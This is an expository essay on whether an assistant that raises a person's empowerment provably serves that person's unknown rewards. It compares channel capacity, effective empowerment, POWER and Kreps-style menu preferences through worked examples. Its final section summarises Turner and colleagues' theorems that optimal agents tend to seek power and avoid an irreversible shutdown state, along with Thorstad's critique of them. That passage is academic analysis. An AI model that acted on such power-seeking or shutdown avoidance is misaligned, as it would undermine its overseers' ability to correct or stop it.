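# When does raising a person's empowerment provably serve rewards nobody has told the assistant?

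## The claim and the quantities it connects

In information theory, empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next. Researchers devised it for single agents such as simulated animals and robots. Some of them later proposed that a machine should raise the empowerment of a person it is helping, especially when it has no information about what the person wants.

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple simulation of this situation. A simulated person on a grid wants to reach one of the squares, but blocks too heavy for the person to move stand in the way. A robot can move the blocks. It receives the positions of the blocks and the person but is not told which square is the goal. The robot can be programmed to estimate the goal from the person's movements and clear a path there, or to move blocks so that the person could reach as many squares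 as possible.

The case for the second program rests on the claim that giving a person more control brings them more reward, whatever they find rewarding. This seems close to obvious in the grid, but not in general. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024) defends a version of the claim but also gives a counterexample. A family that has a child gives up many possible holidays, and nobody wants an assistant that protects those holidays by stopping the family from having a child. So the claim needs conditions, and stating them requires some definitions.

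### States, rewards and choices

The proofs use variants of one model, the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, such as a particular arrangement of person, robot and blocks. The person and the robot each pick an action, and the two actions and the current state together determine the probabilities of the next state. A policy gives the probability of each action in every state. The person's policy is usually written π_H and the robot's π_R.

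The reward R(s) is a number that measures how good state s is for the person. The robot has no access to it. Some wishes concern a whole course of events rather than a single state, such as never entering a certain room, or eating an apple after finishing the coffee. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) give these two examples in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* and point out that they fit the model once each state also records the history that led to it.

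A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later steps count. The value of a situation is the expected sum

V = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

If every state carries a reward of 1, the sum is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. This is roughly the number of steps that contribute significantly to the sum. Value depends on both policies, which is why a robot can help.

A perfect chooser always takes the action with the highest value. Most of the literature on assistance uses a looser model, the Boltzmann-rational person, who chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × its value), where β is the rationality coefficient. With two actions worth 1 and 0, such a person picks the better one 50% of the time at β = 0, 73% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 5. Only the product of β and value matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, and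 a figure for β means little without a fixed reward scale.

Myers and colleagues assume a person of this kind and calculate the value of each action given the robot's actual policy. In effect, the person acts as if they knew how the robot will behave. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, do not assume this, on the ground that people observe a robot's past behaviour but not its policy.

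### Mutual information and the two kinds of empowerment

Picture a panel with two buttons and two lamps. The left button lights the red lamp and the right button lights the green one. Suppose the person presses each button half the time. An onlooker who cannot see the hand is wholly unsure which lamp will come on, an uncertainty of one bit. Once the onlooker learns which button the person pressed, no uncertainty remains. Mutual information is the size of this reduction:

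I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

Here A is the action, S′ is the state that follows, and H is the entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, with H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. On the working panel the mutual information is one bit. If someone rewires the panel so that both buttons light the red lamp, the mutual information drops to zero. If loose wiring makes each button light its own lamp only nine times in ten and the other lamp otherwise, then 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the lamp remain once the button is known, and the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

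The figure also depends on the person's habits. Someone who presses left nine times in ten on the working panel generates 0.47 bits. Someone who always presses left generates none, although the right button works perfectly well. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, removed this dependence. They defined empowerment as a channel capacity, the largest mutual information that any way of choosing actions could produce:

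empowerment(s) = max over p(a₁,…,aₙ) of I(A₁,…,Aₙ; Sₙ | s)

The agent performs a sequence of n actions from state s, and Sₙ is the result n steps later. The working panel gives anyone who uses it one bit of empowerment, and the loose panel gives 0.53 bits. In the original definition, the result is what the agent's own sensors register, so control the agent never perceives doesn't count. Work on assistance usually uses the state of the world instead.

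When chance plays no part, empowerment is log₂ of the number of different end states the person can bring about. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a grid cell with four open neighbours and four possible moves, where empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A person with a block on every side can only stay put, so their empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If the robot removes one block, there are two possible outcomes and empowerment rises to one bit. Extra routes to the same end state do not raise empowerment. Two successive moves from the middle of an open grid can be made in 16 ways but end on only nine different squares, so two-step empowerment is log₂ 9, about 3.2 bits, and not 4. Du and colleagues make the same point with a robot that operates four doors. Opening a door too small for the person does not raise empowerment, and neither does opening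 one that leads where another open door already leads.

Capacity concerns what a person could do. The distribution over actions that achieves the maximum is used to score a state, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues stress, and nobody has to act according to it. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) gives the example of a cliff, where an agent that seeks empowerment may prefer a place from which it could jump, even if it never jumps.

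Effective empowerment, the quantity that Myers and colleagues introduced, drops the maximum. It is the mutual information under the way the person actually behaves, added up along the way:

E(π_H, π_R) = expected value of Σ γᵗ I(Aₜ; S⁺ | sₜ)

Aₜ is the person's action at step t, and S⁺ is the state a random number of steps later, on average roughly 1/(1 − γ). The discount factor γ therefore sets both how far ahead an action's effects are measured and how much weight later actions get. Realised mutual information replaced capacity partly because a robot can collect data on what a person does, but not on what the person would do under a more influential policy. The change was also meant to make the measure reflect the behaviours people find useful. For any given action and outcome, the realised mutual information cannot exceed the capacity, because capacity is the maximum over possible behaviours,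 including the person's real one.

The gap between the two measures can be wide, and it can widen as a person gets better at choosing. The figures in this example are calculated from the definitions, not taken from a published result. A person at the working panel wants the red lamp, worth 1, and not the green one, worth 0. At β = 0 the person presses at random, gets the red lamp half the time, and has an effective empowerment of one bit. At β = 5 the person gets the red lamp 99.3% of the time, and effective empowerment falls to 0.06 bits, because an onlooker who knows the person's habits can predict the press. Capacity stays at one bit throughout. If the onlooker does not know the reward, and half of all users want red and half want green, the presses split evenly and effective empowerment returns to one bit, even for perfect choosers. Anyone who uses effective empowerment as a stand-in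 for reward therefore has to specify whether the calculation holds the person's reward fixed or averages over many rewards.

### From a drive for one agent to a way of helping another

Klyubin and colleagues made the 2005 proposal to replace utility functions that designers build by hand for each task, not to guide assistance. They looked for what sugar for a bacterium, rank for a chimpanzee and money for a person have in common, and concluded that all three bring more options. They were encouraged by the board game Othello, where play improved once strategists discovered mobility, the number of moves open to a player. They wrote that a player with more moves is better off "on the average" and should seek mobility with everything else being equal. The title of a companion paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, repeats the second condition. Both conditions matter for the proofs, because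 an average has to be taken over some distribution and other things are often not equal.

Salge and Polani applied the idea to a human partner. The robot still chooses its own actions, but now to raise the person's empowerment. In one of their simulations, a laser beam crosses the room and would stop a person but not harm the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot blocks the beam so that the person can get past, and low when the robot stands close by and gets in the way. They offered this as a heuristic in the spirit of Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not harm a human being, and expressly did not claim that it was a complete account of ethical behaviour.

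Du and colleagues then turned the heuristic into a training method and, by their account, were the first to test it successfully with real users. They gave the assistant its own reward, which added a constant times the person's estimated empowerment to general requirements such as avoiding collisions. Four years later, Myers and colleagues published what they describe as the first formal link between maximising empowerment and maximising reward. In their theorem, effective empowerment sets a lower limit on the person's average reward. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) has since applied the approach to language models, with a programming assistant trained to write the predictable stretch of code and stop where the programmer faces a real decision.

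The main alternative to raising a person's empowerment is the assistance game, a framework from 2016 in which robot and person share one reward function that only the person knows, and the robot has to learn it from the person's behaviour. Heitzig and Potham object that this requires a true reward function to exist and to be identifiable, whereas human goals change and different goals can produce the same behaviour. Myers and colleagues add that people may act badly by their own standards or not know their goals, and that a machine that optimises a slightly wrong reward can do real harm. Ellis and colleagues note that asking questions interrupts the user.

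In one case from the grid simulation, a robot that tries to infer the person's goal is mistaken or unsure about it and moves a block onto the square the person wants. The person walks to the adjacent square and waits. Waiting gives the robot no new evidence about the goal, so it never corrects its error, and the two stay there until time runs out. A robot that raised the person's empowerment would move the block without needing to find out why the person was standing there. But Du and colleagues found that inference worked better when the list of possible goals was short and contained the right one, so the argument for empowerment is stronger when the robot knows less about the person's goal.

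### Three strengths of guarantee

"More control means more reward" can mean several things, and what has to be proved depends on which one is meant. Let V_R(π_R) be the reward that a person with reward function R obtains when the robot follows policy π_R, and suppose that another policy, π_R′, gives the person more empowerment.

The strongest reading is a guarantee for every reward: V_R(π_R′) ≥ V_R(π_R) for all R, so nobody does worse, whatever they want. A weaker reading requires the inequality to hold only on average, for the mean of V_R over a reward distribution, which assigns assumed probabilities to the rewards a person might have. The distribution can describe the designer's uncertainty about one person or the variety within a population. A guarantee for every reward implies a guarantee on average under any distribution, but the reverse does not hold.

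Raising empowerment can increase the average reward across possible wishes while lowering the reward for a particular person, as another illustrative calculation shows. Suppose one panel has two buttons, which light a red and a green lamp, and a second panel has four, for green, blue, yellow and white. Empowerment is one bit on the first panel and two bits on the second. A person who always chooses the best button wants exactly one of the five lamps, and gets a reward of 1 for lighting it and 0 otherwise. If the five wishes are equally likely, a robot that replaces the first panel with the second raises the average reward from 2/5 to 4/5. But if the person wants red, their reward falls from 1 to 0.

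The remaining reading is that empowerment sets a floor on the average reward, which is at least f(empowerment) for some increasing function f. The theorem of Myers and colleagues takes this form. Unlike a comparison between two policies, a floor guarantees a minimum level of reward, but it permits losses. If an assistant's help raises the floor from 0.2 to 0.4 while the reward the person obtains drops from 0.9 to 0.5, the guarantee still holds. A floor on an average also depends on every assumption used in the average about which rewards are likely.

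All of these guarantees rest on premises, and the same panels show what can happen when the premises about the person's choices or rewards fail. If the person presses buttons at random and the five wishes are equally likely, they get the lamp they want one time in five on either panel. The swap therefore gains them nothing, even though it doubles both their empowerment and their effective empowerment. If nine people in ten want red and the rest divide evenly among the other four lamps, the swap cuts the average for perfect choosers from 0.925 to 0.10.

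The panels leave out time. In the laser simulation, the empowerment measure covers only a few steps, so the robot has a reason to shade the beam only when the person is close enough to pass it within those steps. A person across the room who will need the passage later has no effect on the robot's choice. The number of steps the measure covers and the time until the person's rewards are separate quantities, and a proof has to relate them.

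They also leave out other people. Myers and colleagues assume a single person and acknowledge that with more than one, a designer must decide whom to empower. Channel capacity has no rule for combining several people's power, which Heitzig and Potham count among its main defects as a goal for machines. If a second person uses the panel, rewiring it to give one of them control over a lamp can take that control from the other.

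## A guarantee for every reward: adding outcomes without removing any

The strongest reading of "more control means more reward" is that nobody does worse, whatever they want. For a perfect chooser, this holds exactly when the person can still bring about everything they could before. This condition depends on which outcomes the person can attain, not how many, so a measure of quantity such as channel capacity cannot replace it. The numerical examples below are illustrative calculations, not published results.

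### The attainable set

Each button on a panel gives the person a probability distribution over lamps, written as a list p with one probability per lamp. On the loosely wired panel, the two buttons give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), with red's probability first. The person can also toss a coin to pick the button. A fair coin gives (0.5, 0.5), and a biased coin can give any other distribution between those of the two buttons. The attainable set K consists of every distribution the person can produce in these ways. It contains every (x, 1 − x) with x from 0.1 to 0.9 on the loosely wired panel, and with x from 0 to 1 on the working panel.

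If R(s) is the reward for outcome s, a distribution p brings an expected reward of p·R = Σ p(s)R(s). A perfect chooser picks the best distribution available and obtains

V_K(R) = max over p in K of p·R

Tossing a coin never increases this maximum, because an average of two rewards cannot exceed the larger one. But allowing coin tosses makes K convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points, and half of the proof depends on this convexity.

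Suppose a robot's help changes the attainable set from K to K′. Then K lies inside K′ if and only if V_K(R) ≤ V_K′(R) for every reward R.

To prove one direction, suppose K lies inside K′. The best distribution in K is then also in K′, so the best in K′ is at least as good.

For the other direction, suppose that K contains some distribution q that K′ lacks. Then for some reward, the person does worse under K′ than under K. To construct one, let p* be the point of K′ closest to q in Euclidean distance, and set R = q − p*. This reward is positive for outcomes that are more likely under q than under p*, and negative for outcomes that are less likely. No p in K′ earns more than p*. If one did, a small enough step from p* towards it would stay inside K′, by convexity, and land closer to q, contradicting the choice of p*. So the person's best reward under K′ is p*·R. Under K they can get at least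 q·R, which is larger by (q − p*)·(q − p*), the squared distance from q to p*.

If a robot replaces the working panel with the loose one, the person can no longer get the distribution (1, 0), which is red for certain. The nearest available distribution is (0.9, 0.1). The constructed reward is 0.1 for red and −0.1 for green, so the person's best result drops from 0.1 to 0.08. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by a positive number, does not change who gains and who loses, so this reward is equivalent to valuing red at 1 and green at 0. On that scale, the person's best result drops from 1 to 0.9.

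The lost distribution can include more than one outcome. Suppose a panel has one button, which lights either red or green with equal probability. A robot replaces it with two buttons, one with an even chance of red or blue and the other with an even chance of green or blue. Someone who wants only red, or only green, still succeeds half the time, and someone who wants only blue now succeeds half the time instead of never. But someone who would be happy with either red or green used to succeed every time and now succeeds half the time. A robot that checked each colour separately would miss this loss. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, report a related failure: an agent that learns the best policy for each single state in turn does not discover every policy that is best for some reward.

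Communication theory has a version of this theorem for channels, which turn input symbols into output symbols with certain probabilities. Nasser (2017), in *On the Input-Degradedness and Input-Equivalence Between Channels*, proved that the attainable set of one channel lies inside that of another exactly when a sender can imitate the first by feeding the second random inputs chosen by a fixed rule. He also proved that this holds exactly when the second channel gives at least as high a chance of correct transmission for every decoder and every distribution of messages. The decoder plays the role of the reward here, because it determines which outputs count as success.

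### Many steps

An assistant usually helps over a long stretch of time. Once the robot's policy is fixed, the robot is simply part of the person's surroundings. Averaging over its actions gives the probabilities of the next state for each action of the person, and the person then faces an ordinary decision process alone. What they attain is no longer one lamp but a pattern of visits to states, which Eysenbach and colleagues write as

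ρ(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

ρ(s) is the share of discounted time the person spends in state s. The shares add up to 1, and (1 − γ) times the value V equals ρ·R, so V is linear in ρ, just as expected reward was linear in p.

The set of attainable ρ is also convex. A person could toss a coin at the start and follow one of two policies from then on, which averages their visit shares. They don't even need to remember how the coin fell. Let x(s, a) be the discounted share of time in which the person is in state s and takes action a. Any possible x satisfies a balance equation:

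Σₐ x(s, a) = (1 − γ)p₀(s) + γ Σ x(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′)

The left side is the total share of state s. The right side is the share from starting in s, where p₀ is the starting distribution, plus the share that flows in from other states. These equations are linear, so their non-negative solutions form a convex polytope, a flat-sided body with finitely many corners, as *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out. Every solution also belongs to an actual policy, a fact that *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026) relies on. That policy chooses action a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the total share of s. A polytope includes its boundary, so a best policy and a closest point always exist. The whole proof still holds with ρ in place of p.

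Three squares, X, Y and Z, lie in a row, with a block on Z and γ = 0.9. The person starts on X and can stay put or move one square per step. Staying on X gives visit shares of (1, 0, 0), and moving to Y and staying there gives (0.1, 0.9, 0). K is the line segment between these two points. If a robot removes the block from the room, the person can also walk to Z and stay there, with shares of (0.1, 0.09, 0.81), and K grows into a triangle. Someone who values only time on Z can now get 81% of the possible maximum instead of nothing, and no other reward's best achievable value falls.

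Some policies can be removed without changing anyone's best result. A person who walks back and forth between X and Y has shares of about (0.53, 0.47, 0), which already lie on the segment. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, call such a visit pattern dominated, because no reward makes it the single best choice. A robot that prevented only the pacing would not reduce the reward a perfect chooser could get. But each corner of the polytope is the single best choice for some reward, so a robot that takes a corner away always harms a person with that reward.

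### Why capacity cannot detect a lost outcome

Enlarging K never lowers channel capacity. If K lies inside K′, every old button has the same effect as some random mix of new buttons. Suppose someone chooses an old button A, draws a new button A′ from the matching mix, and presses A′. The result S′ depends on A only through A′. By the data-processing inequality, passing a signal through an extra step cannot add information, so I(A; S′) ≤ I(A′; S′). The right side is at most the capacity of the new panel. When A is chosen in the most informative way, the left side equals the capacity of the old panel.

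The reverse does not hold. Suppose two buttons produce outcomes A and B with certainty, and a robot replaces them with four buttons that produce C, D, E and F. This is the earlier swap of lamp panels, but without the shared green lamp. Empowerment again doubles, but people who want A or B can no longer get it.

The reason is that capacity was designed for sending messages. *A Characterization of the Shannon Ordering of Communication Channels* (2017) describes Claude Shannon's way of comparing channels, in which one channel contains another if the sender and receiver can use the first to simulate the second by processing its input and output. The four-button panel contains the two-button panel in this sense, because the sender and receiver can agree that C stands for A and D stands for B. That agreement works for sending messages, but it doesn't help someone who wants A itself.

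Geometry gives another view of the same defect. Eysenbach and colleagues use a classic result that expresses capacity as a radius:

capacity = min over ρ of max over p in K of D(p ‖ ρ)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p ‖ ρ) = Σ p(s) log₂(p(s)/ρ(s)), measures how far p lies from ρ. The formula gives the distance from the centre of K to its furthest point, where the centre is the distribution that makes this distance as small as possible. For the outcomes A and B, the centre is (½, ½) and each outcome lies one bit away. For C, D, E and F, each lies two bits from the centre. Adding points to K never reduces the radius, but the radius doesn't show where K is. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* describes empowerment as the size of this polytope. "Size" here means the radius, so a bigger polytope need not contain a smaller one.

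A robot can even remove an outcome distribution without changing capacity at all. Suppose three buttons give these probabilities for outcomes A, B and C:

| Button | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Second | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Third | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The best way to send information is to use the first two buttons equally often. Their average outcome distribution is (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), and each button's own distribution diverges from it by 0.45 bits. The third button's diverges by only 0.06 bits, so the best strategy never uses it, and adding it leaves capacity at 0.45 bits. But a person who wants C succeeds 20% of the time with the third button and 10% without it.

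Larger problems typically also have corners that do not affect the measure. Eysenbach and colleagues studied agents that prepare for unknown tasks by learning a repertoire of policies that maximizes the mutual information between policy and visited states. They proved that every policy in the repertoire is best for some reward, but that, barring special coincidences, the repertoire contains at most as many distinct policies as there are states. The polytope can have as many corners as there are deterministic policies. With ten states and four actions, that is 4¹⁰, or about a million corners, of which at most ten would affect the measure.

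Effective empowerment, the mutual information under the person's actual behaviour, can fall when K grows. For example, a person who likes red and green lamps equally and presses each button half the time has an effective empowerment of one bit. A robot then adds a button for a gold lamp, which they like better. They now press that button every time, so their effective empowerment drops to zero even though their reward has gone up.

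### Larger menus in economics

Economists have studied the same comparison as a matter of preference, going back to Koopmans (1962) in *On Flexibility of Future Preference*. Kreps (1979) proved the theorem that later authors build on in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*. In his model, a person chooses a menu today and picks one item from it later. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, give the example of someone who must commit now to the menu for a dinner several months away.

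A person who already knows what they will want can rank menus by the best item on each. A menu with fish and steak is then exactly as good as the better of the two one-dish menus. Suppes, in *Maximizing Freedom of Decision*, remarks that a rule of this kind eliminates freedom and keeps only expected utility. Kreps was interested in people who strictly prefer the longer menu to both of the shorter ones. He imposed three conditions on how a person ranks menus drawn from a finite list of items:

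- The ranking is complete and consistent. The person can compare any two menus, and if x is at least as good as y and y at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.
- A menu is at least as good as every menu made from part of it.
- If adding the items in y to menu x brings no improvement, then adding them to a longer menu that includes x brings none either.

His theorem says that a ranking meets these conditions exactly when some set of possible future tastes s, with a utility U(b, s) for each item b under each taste, reproduces it through the formula

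V(x) = Σ over s of max over b in x of U(b, s)

So the person ranks menus as if they were unsure of their future tastes but expected to learn them before dinner and then order the dish they like best. If one possible taste values only fish and another values only steak, each at 1, a menu with just one of the dishes scores 1 and a menu with both scores 2.

Adding items to x cannot lower the term for any taste in this sum, so the guarantee holds for every reward. When two menus each lack something the other has, some terms may be higher for one menu and some for the other. The ranking then depends on which tastes the sum includes and how much weight each gets.

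Kreps assumed, in the second condition, that a person never finds a larger menu worse, and derived what such a person's choices must look like. Because he did not prove this assumption, his result supports empowerment less than it may seem to. Dekel and colleagues drop the assumption for most of their analysis, because a person may want to commit themselves for strategic reasons, fear temptation or find a long menu hard to analyse.

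The theorem also does not determine the tastes. Dekel and colleagues take someone who ranks menus of up to three items by the number of items. One set that fits this ranking has three tastes, each with a different favourite worth 2 and the other items worth 1. Menus of one, two and three items then score 4, 5 and 6. Another set has no ties, with items worth 2, 1 and 0 in rotating order, and the scores are 3, 5 and 6. Both sets give the same ranking but have no taste in common. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, adds that standard models of this type cannot separate what the tastes are from how likely the person thinks each one is. Dekel and colleagues restored uniqueness by letting menus contain lotteries and requiring each future taste to rank lotteries by expected utility.

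When each button has one certain result, empowerment also ranks menus by length, because capacity is then the logarithm of the number of results. An assistant that maximises empowerment in such a world therefore behaves like one of Kreps's choosers whose tastes treat all the items alike. The theorem doesn't imply that the person the assistant is helping has those tastes.

### What "more options never hurt" assumes

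The easy half of the proof, in which a larger K′ cannot hurt, looks almost too simple to fail. It nevertheless uses five premises.

The guarantee assumes that the person chooses perfectly, because the proof compares the best point of K with the best point of K′. Someone who presses buttons at random does not reach either. If such a person wants one of two lamps and a robot adds two more that they don't want, their chance of getting the one they want falls from a half to a quarter.

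The guarantee assumes that the person knows what the options do. If a robot secretly swaps the wires of the red and green buttons, K doesn't change, but a person who wants red and presses the familiar button gets green. Over many steps, the assumption requires the person to know how the robot will respond to every move, and Heitzig and Potham choose not to assume this. Not knowing about the new options does no harm by itself, as long as the person can still recognise the old ones and use them as before.

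The guarantee also assumes that the act of choosing doesn't lower the person's reward. If reading each label subtracts 0.02 and the person has to read all of them, then adding ten buttons that raise the best available reward from 0.8 to 0.9 leaves them 0.1 worse off. Choice overload, to the extent that it occurs in real people, would violate both this premise and the first.

The proof uses the same R on both sides of the inequality, so it assumes that the reward depends only on the outcome. A person who is trying to give up drinking may prefer a bare fridge to a stocked one even on evenings when they drink nothing, so the reward for "drank nothing" changes with the options available. A modeller can restore the assumption by making the contents of the fridge part of the outcome. But then stocking the fridge removes the outcome "drank nothing beside a bare fridge", so K no longer lies inside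 K′.

Finally, the guarantee assumes that nobody else reacts to the new options, so the old actions keep their old effects. If a negotiator gains the option of backing down, the opponent may push harder, and standing firm would then no longer lead to the same distribution of outcomes.

### How often an assistant can meet the condition

Some kinds of help add outcomes without removing any. The door-operating robot of Du and colleagues can open a second door and leave the first open. A robot can push a block out of a doorway into a corner that the person could not reach before and still cannot. Software can grant access to a file or add an undo command that a user may ignore.

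Most physical help adds some outcomes and removes others. In the grid, a block moved off one square has to occupy another. If the person could have reached that other square, the move harms them if they wanted to be there. The block can also lengthen the route to a goal that stays reachable. When γ = 0.9, a person who reaches a goal after three steps and stays there spends 0.9³, or 73%, of discounted time on it. If the block forces a two-step detour, the share drops to 0.9⁵, or 59%. The person can no longer achieve the old visit distribution, which counts as a loss under the theorem.

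Counting the possible sets of outcomes gives a rough idea of how restrictive the condition is. Suppose a person can attain two outcomes out of ten with certainty, and a robot can replace that pair with any four of the ten. All 210 possible sets of four raise empowerment from one bit to two, but only 28 of them, about 13%, include both original outcomes. With twenty possible outcomes, the figure is 153 out of 4,845, or about 3%. Real assistants don't choose changes at random, but the capacity objective doesn't favour the few sets that keep both original outcomes.

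The share also depends on how finely outcomes are described. If a state records only where the person stands, many changes can pass. If it records the whole history, including what the robot did, then "reached the square while the block stayed put" is a separate outcome, and a robot that moves the block removes it. At that level of detail, almost any visible help fails the test. To use the condition, a designer has to decide in advance which differences nobody could care about, and that decision is an assumption about rewards.

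Inclusion does handle one case better than size does. When the family is choosing between having a child and taking holidays, K initially includes having the child, so an assistant that blocked that choice would remove an outcome from K. This interference would fail the inclusion test even if it left the family with more destinations.

But inclusion works better as a check than as a goal. It can show that a change is safe for every perfect chooser, but it can't rank two changes that each remove something. If a robot can free either of two squares, and either move blocks a third, the theorem gives no reason to prefer one move. To choose, the robot needs some estimate of which squares people are likely to want.

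## A guarantee on average: which rewards are assumed to be likely

When a robot can free either of two squares and each move blocks a third, inclusion doesn't rank the moves. Averaging over a reward distribution does, by giving each move a score that depends on the assumed probabilities. Numerical examples without a named source are again illustrative calculations.

### Average optimal value and POWER

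Let D be the reward distribution. Turner and colleagues define the average optimal value of a state s as

V̄(s) = mean over R from D of V*(s, R)

where V*(s, R) is the value that a perfect chooser with reward R obtains from s onwards. Apart from a constant factor of 1 − γ, this is the mean of V_K(R), the best reward in the attainable set K.

The simplest case is a single choice among n certain outcomes, with each outcome's reward independent and uniform between 0 and 1. One outcome is worth 1/2 on average. With n outcomes, the best reward is at most x only if all n rewards are, which has probability xⁿ. The average best reward is therefore

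∫₀¹ (1 − xⁿ) dx = n/(n + 1)

A choice of two outcomes is worth 2/3 and a choice of three is worth 3/4. Going from ten outcomes to twenty adds a full bit of capacity but only 0.04 of value.

Over many steps, average optimal value has two defects as a measure of control. It includes the reward of the current state, which the person can no longer influence, and it usually grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues correct both in the measure they call POWER:

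POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × mean over R from D of [V*(s, R) − R(s)]

Subtracting the current state's reward leaves γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …. These weights add up to γ/(1 − γ), so the factor in front turns the sum into a weighted average of future rewards. Under independent uniform rewards, someone permanently stuck in one state has an average optimal value of 5 at γ = 0.9 and 50 at γ = 0.99, but a POWER of 1/2 in both cases. Someone who can also move to a second state and stay there has a POWER of 2/3. Turner and colleagues include an intermediate case, where anyone who enters the second state must return on the next step. The person can collect its reward only every other step, and POWER at γ = 0.9 is 0.59.

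The corrections matter less for an assistant than for a theory of power. If a robot compares two ways of helping a person from the same state, the subtraction and the factor are the same for both, so POWER and average optimal value rank them the same way. The rankings can differ only for starting states that have different average rewards under D.

### True by definition, under two conditions

If the person chooses perfectly and D is the correct distribution, average optimal value is the average reward the person obtains, so no theorem is needed to show that a robot that raises one raises the other. *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow's paper on whether agents with unknown desires would pursue common means, makes a similar point about power. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without cost, it is a tautology that power is useful.

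For an assistant, the tautology at least identifies the right target. But all the substance now lies in the two conditions.

Turner and colleagues use a lottery to show what can go wrong with the first condition. Some policy buys the winning ticket, but nobody would say that a person therefore has the power to win. They propose replacing the optimal policy with the best policy the agent knows. In their example, one room has two outcomes that are easy to find. The other has three, but two of them can each be reached only by one particular action out of an astronomical number. With uniform rewards, someone who chooses optimally averages 2/3 in the first room and 3/4 in the second. Someone who has not found the rare actions averages 2/3 in the first and 1/2 in the second. The revised measure still equals the person's average reward, provided the designer knows what the person knows.

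Even when both conditions hold, the guarantee is for the average across rewards, so most rewards may not benefit. Turner and colleagues describe a fork where one route leads to three possible final states and the other leads more directly to two of the same three. For a very patient agent, the first route has a POWER of 3/4 and the second 2/3, yet the second is the better choice for two thirds of rewards. People who want the third state gain a lot from the first route, but everyone else takes longer to reach the state they want.

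### Capacity can rank two devices the other way round

Interface X has two buttons. One always produces outcome A and the other always produces outcome B, so X never produces outcome C. Interface Y has three buttons, one for each outcome. Each button produces its intended outcome with probability 0.7 and each of the other two with probability 0.15.

X has a capacity of one bit. Pressing all three buttons equally often sends the most information through Y. The outcome then has log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits of uncertainty, of which 1.181 bits remain once the button is known, so Y has a capacity of 0.404 bits. A robot that maximises capacity would therefore install X.

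Now suppose each person wants exactly one of the three outcomes, and all three goals are equally likely. On X, people who want A or B always succeed and people who want C never do, so the average success rate is 66.7%. On Y, everyone succeeds 70% of the time, so Y is better on average.

Y's advantage is small and depends on the prior. Replacing X with Y raises the success rate by 0.7 for people who want C and lowers it by 0.3 for everyone else. If c is the share of people who want C, the average change is 0.7c − 0.3(1 − c) = c − 0.3. Y is therefore better on average if more than 30% of people want C, and under the uniform prior 33% do. Capacity doesn't depend on c, so it stays higher for X even if everyone wants C.

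Capacity can also fail to reflect differences in what people can do along the way. Turner and colleagues compare two layouts in which an agent passes through an intermediate state and later reaches another. In one layout the first choice fixes the later state, and in the other the agent can choose the two independently. Empowerment is the same in both layouts because the agent can reach equally many states at each step. But in the first layout, someone may be unable to get both the intermediate state and the later state they want. If each layout has two intermediate and two later states with independent uniform rewards, the highest total reward available is 1.23 on average in the first and 1.33 in the second.

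### "Uniform" depends on how states are described

Suppose A is coffee, B is juice and C is tea. One machine serves coffee or juice, and another serves only tea. If each person wants one of the three drinks and all three are equally likely, the first machine satisfies 2/3 of people and the second 1/3.

Suppose the tea comes in ten cups that differ only in their serial numbers, and the tea machine lets the user pick the cup. A designer who records serial numbers has twelve outcomes, two without tea and ten with it. If each of the twelve is equally likely to be the person's goal, the coffee and juice machine satisfies 2/12 of people and the tea machine 10/12. The machines and the people are the same as before, but the designer's more detailed description has raised the assumed probability that a person wants tea from 1/3 to 10/12.

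The same reversal occurs when every outcome has its own independent uniform reward. Without serial numbers, the coffee and juice machine is worth 2/3 and the tea machine 1/2. With them, the tea machine is worth 10/11, because each serial number counts as another chance of something the person would love. A prior of this kind gives zero probability to the most natural case, in which the person likes all ten cups equally. (Capacity depends on the description too. For the tea machine it goes from zero to 3.3 bits.)

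What counts as a uniform distribution of rewards therefore depends on how we list the states, and no list is neutral. The theorem of Myers and colleagues also depends on this list, because its "skill coverage" assumption is that rewards are uniformly distributed.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) uses the same device against Turner and colleagues' theorems about artificial agents. In one of their environments, an agent can enter either of two rooms or a shutdown state it can never leave. Entering a room keeps more options open, and the theorems imply that most ways of assigning rewards to states favour doing so. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move between but never leave. Each state might be a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorems imply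 that most assignments favour entering it.

A defender could reply that any sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad is sympathetic to this reply but points out that anyone who makes it gives up the counting of states that the original conclusion relied on. The designer of the drinks machines faces the same choice, and can treat the ten cups as one outcome only by assuming that people don't care about serial numbers.

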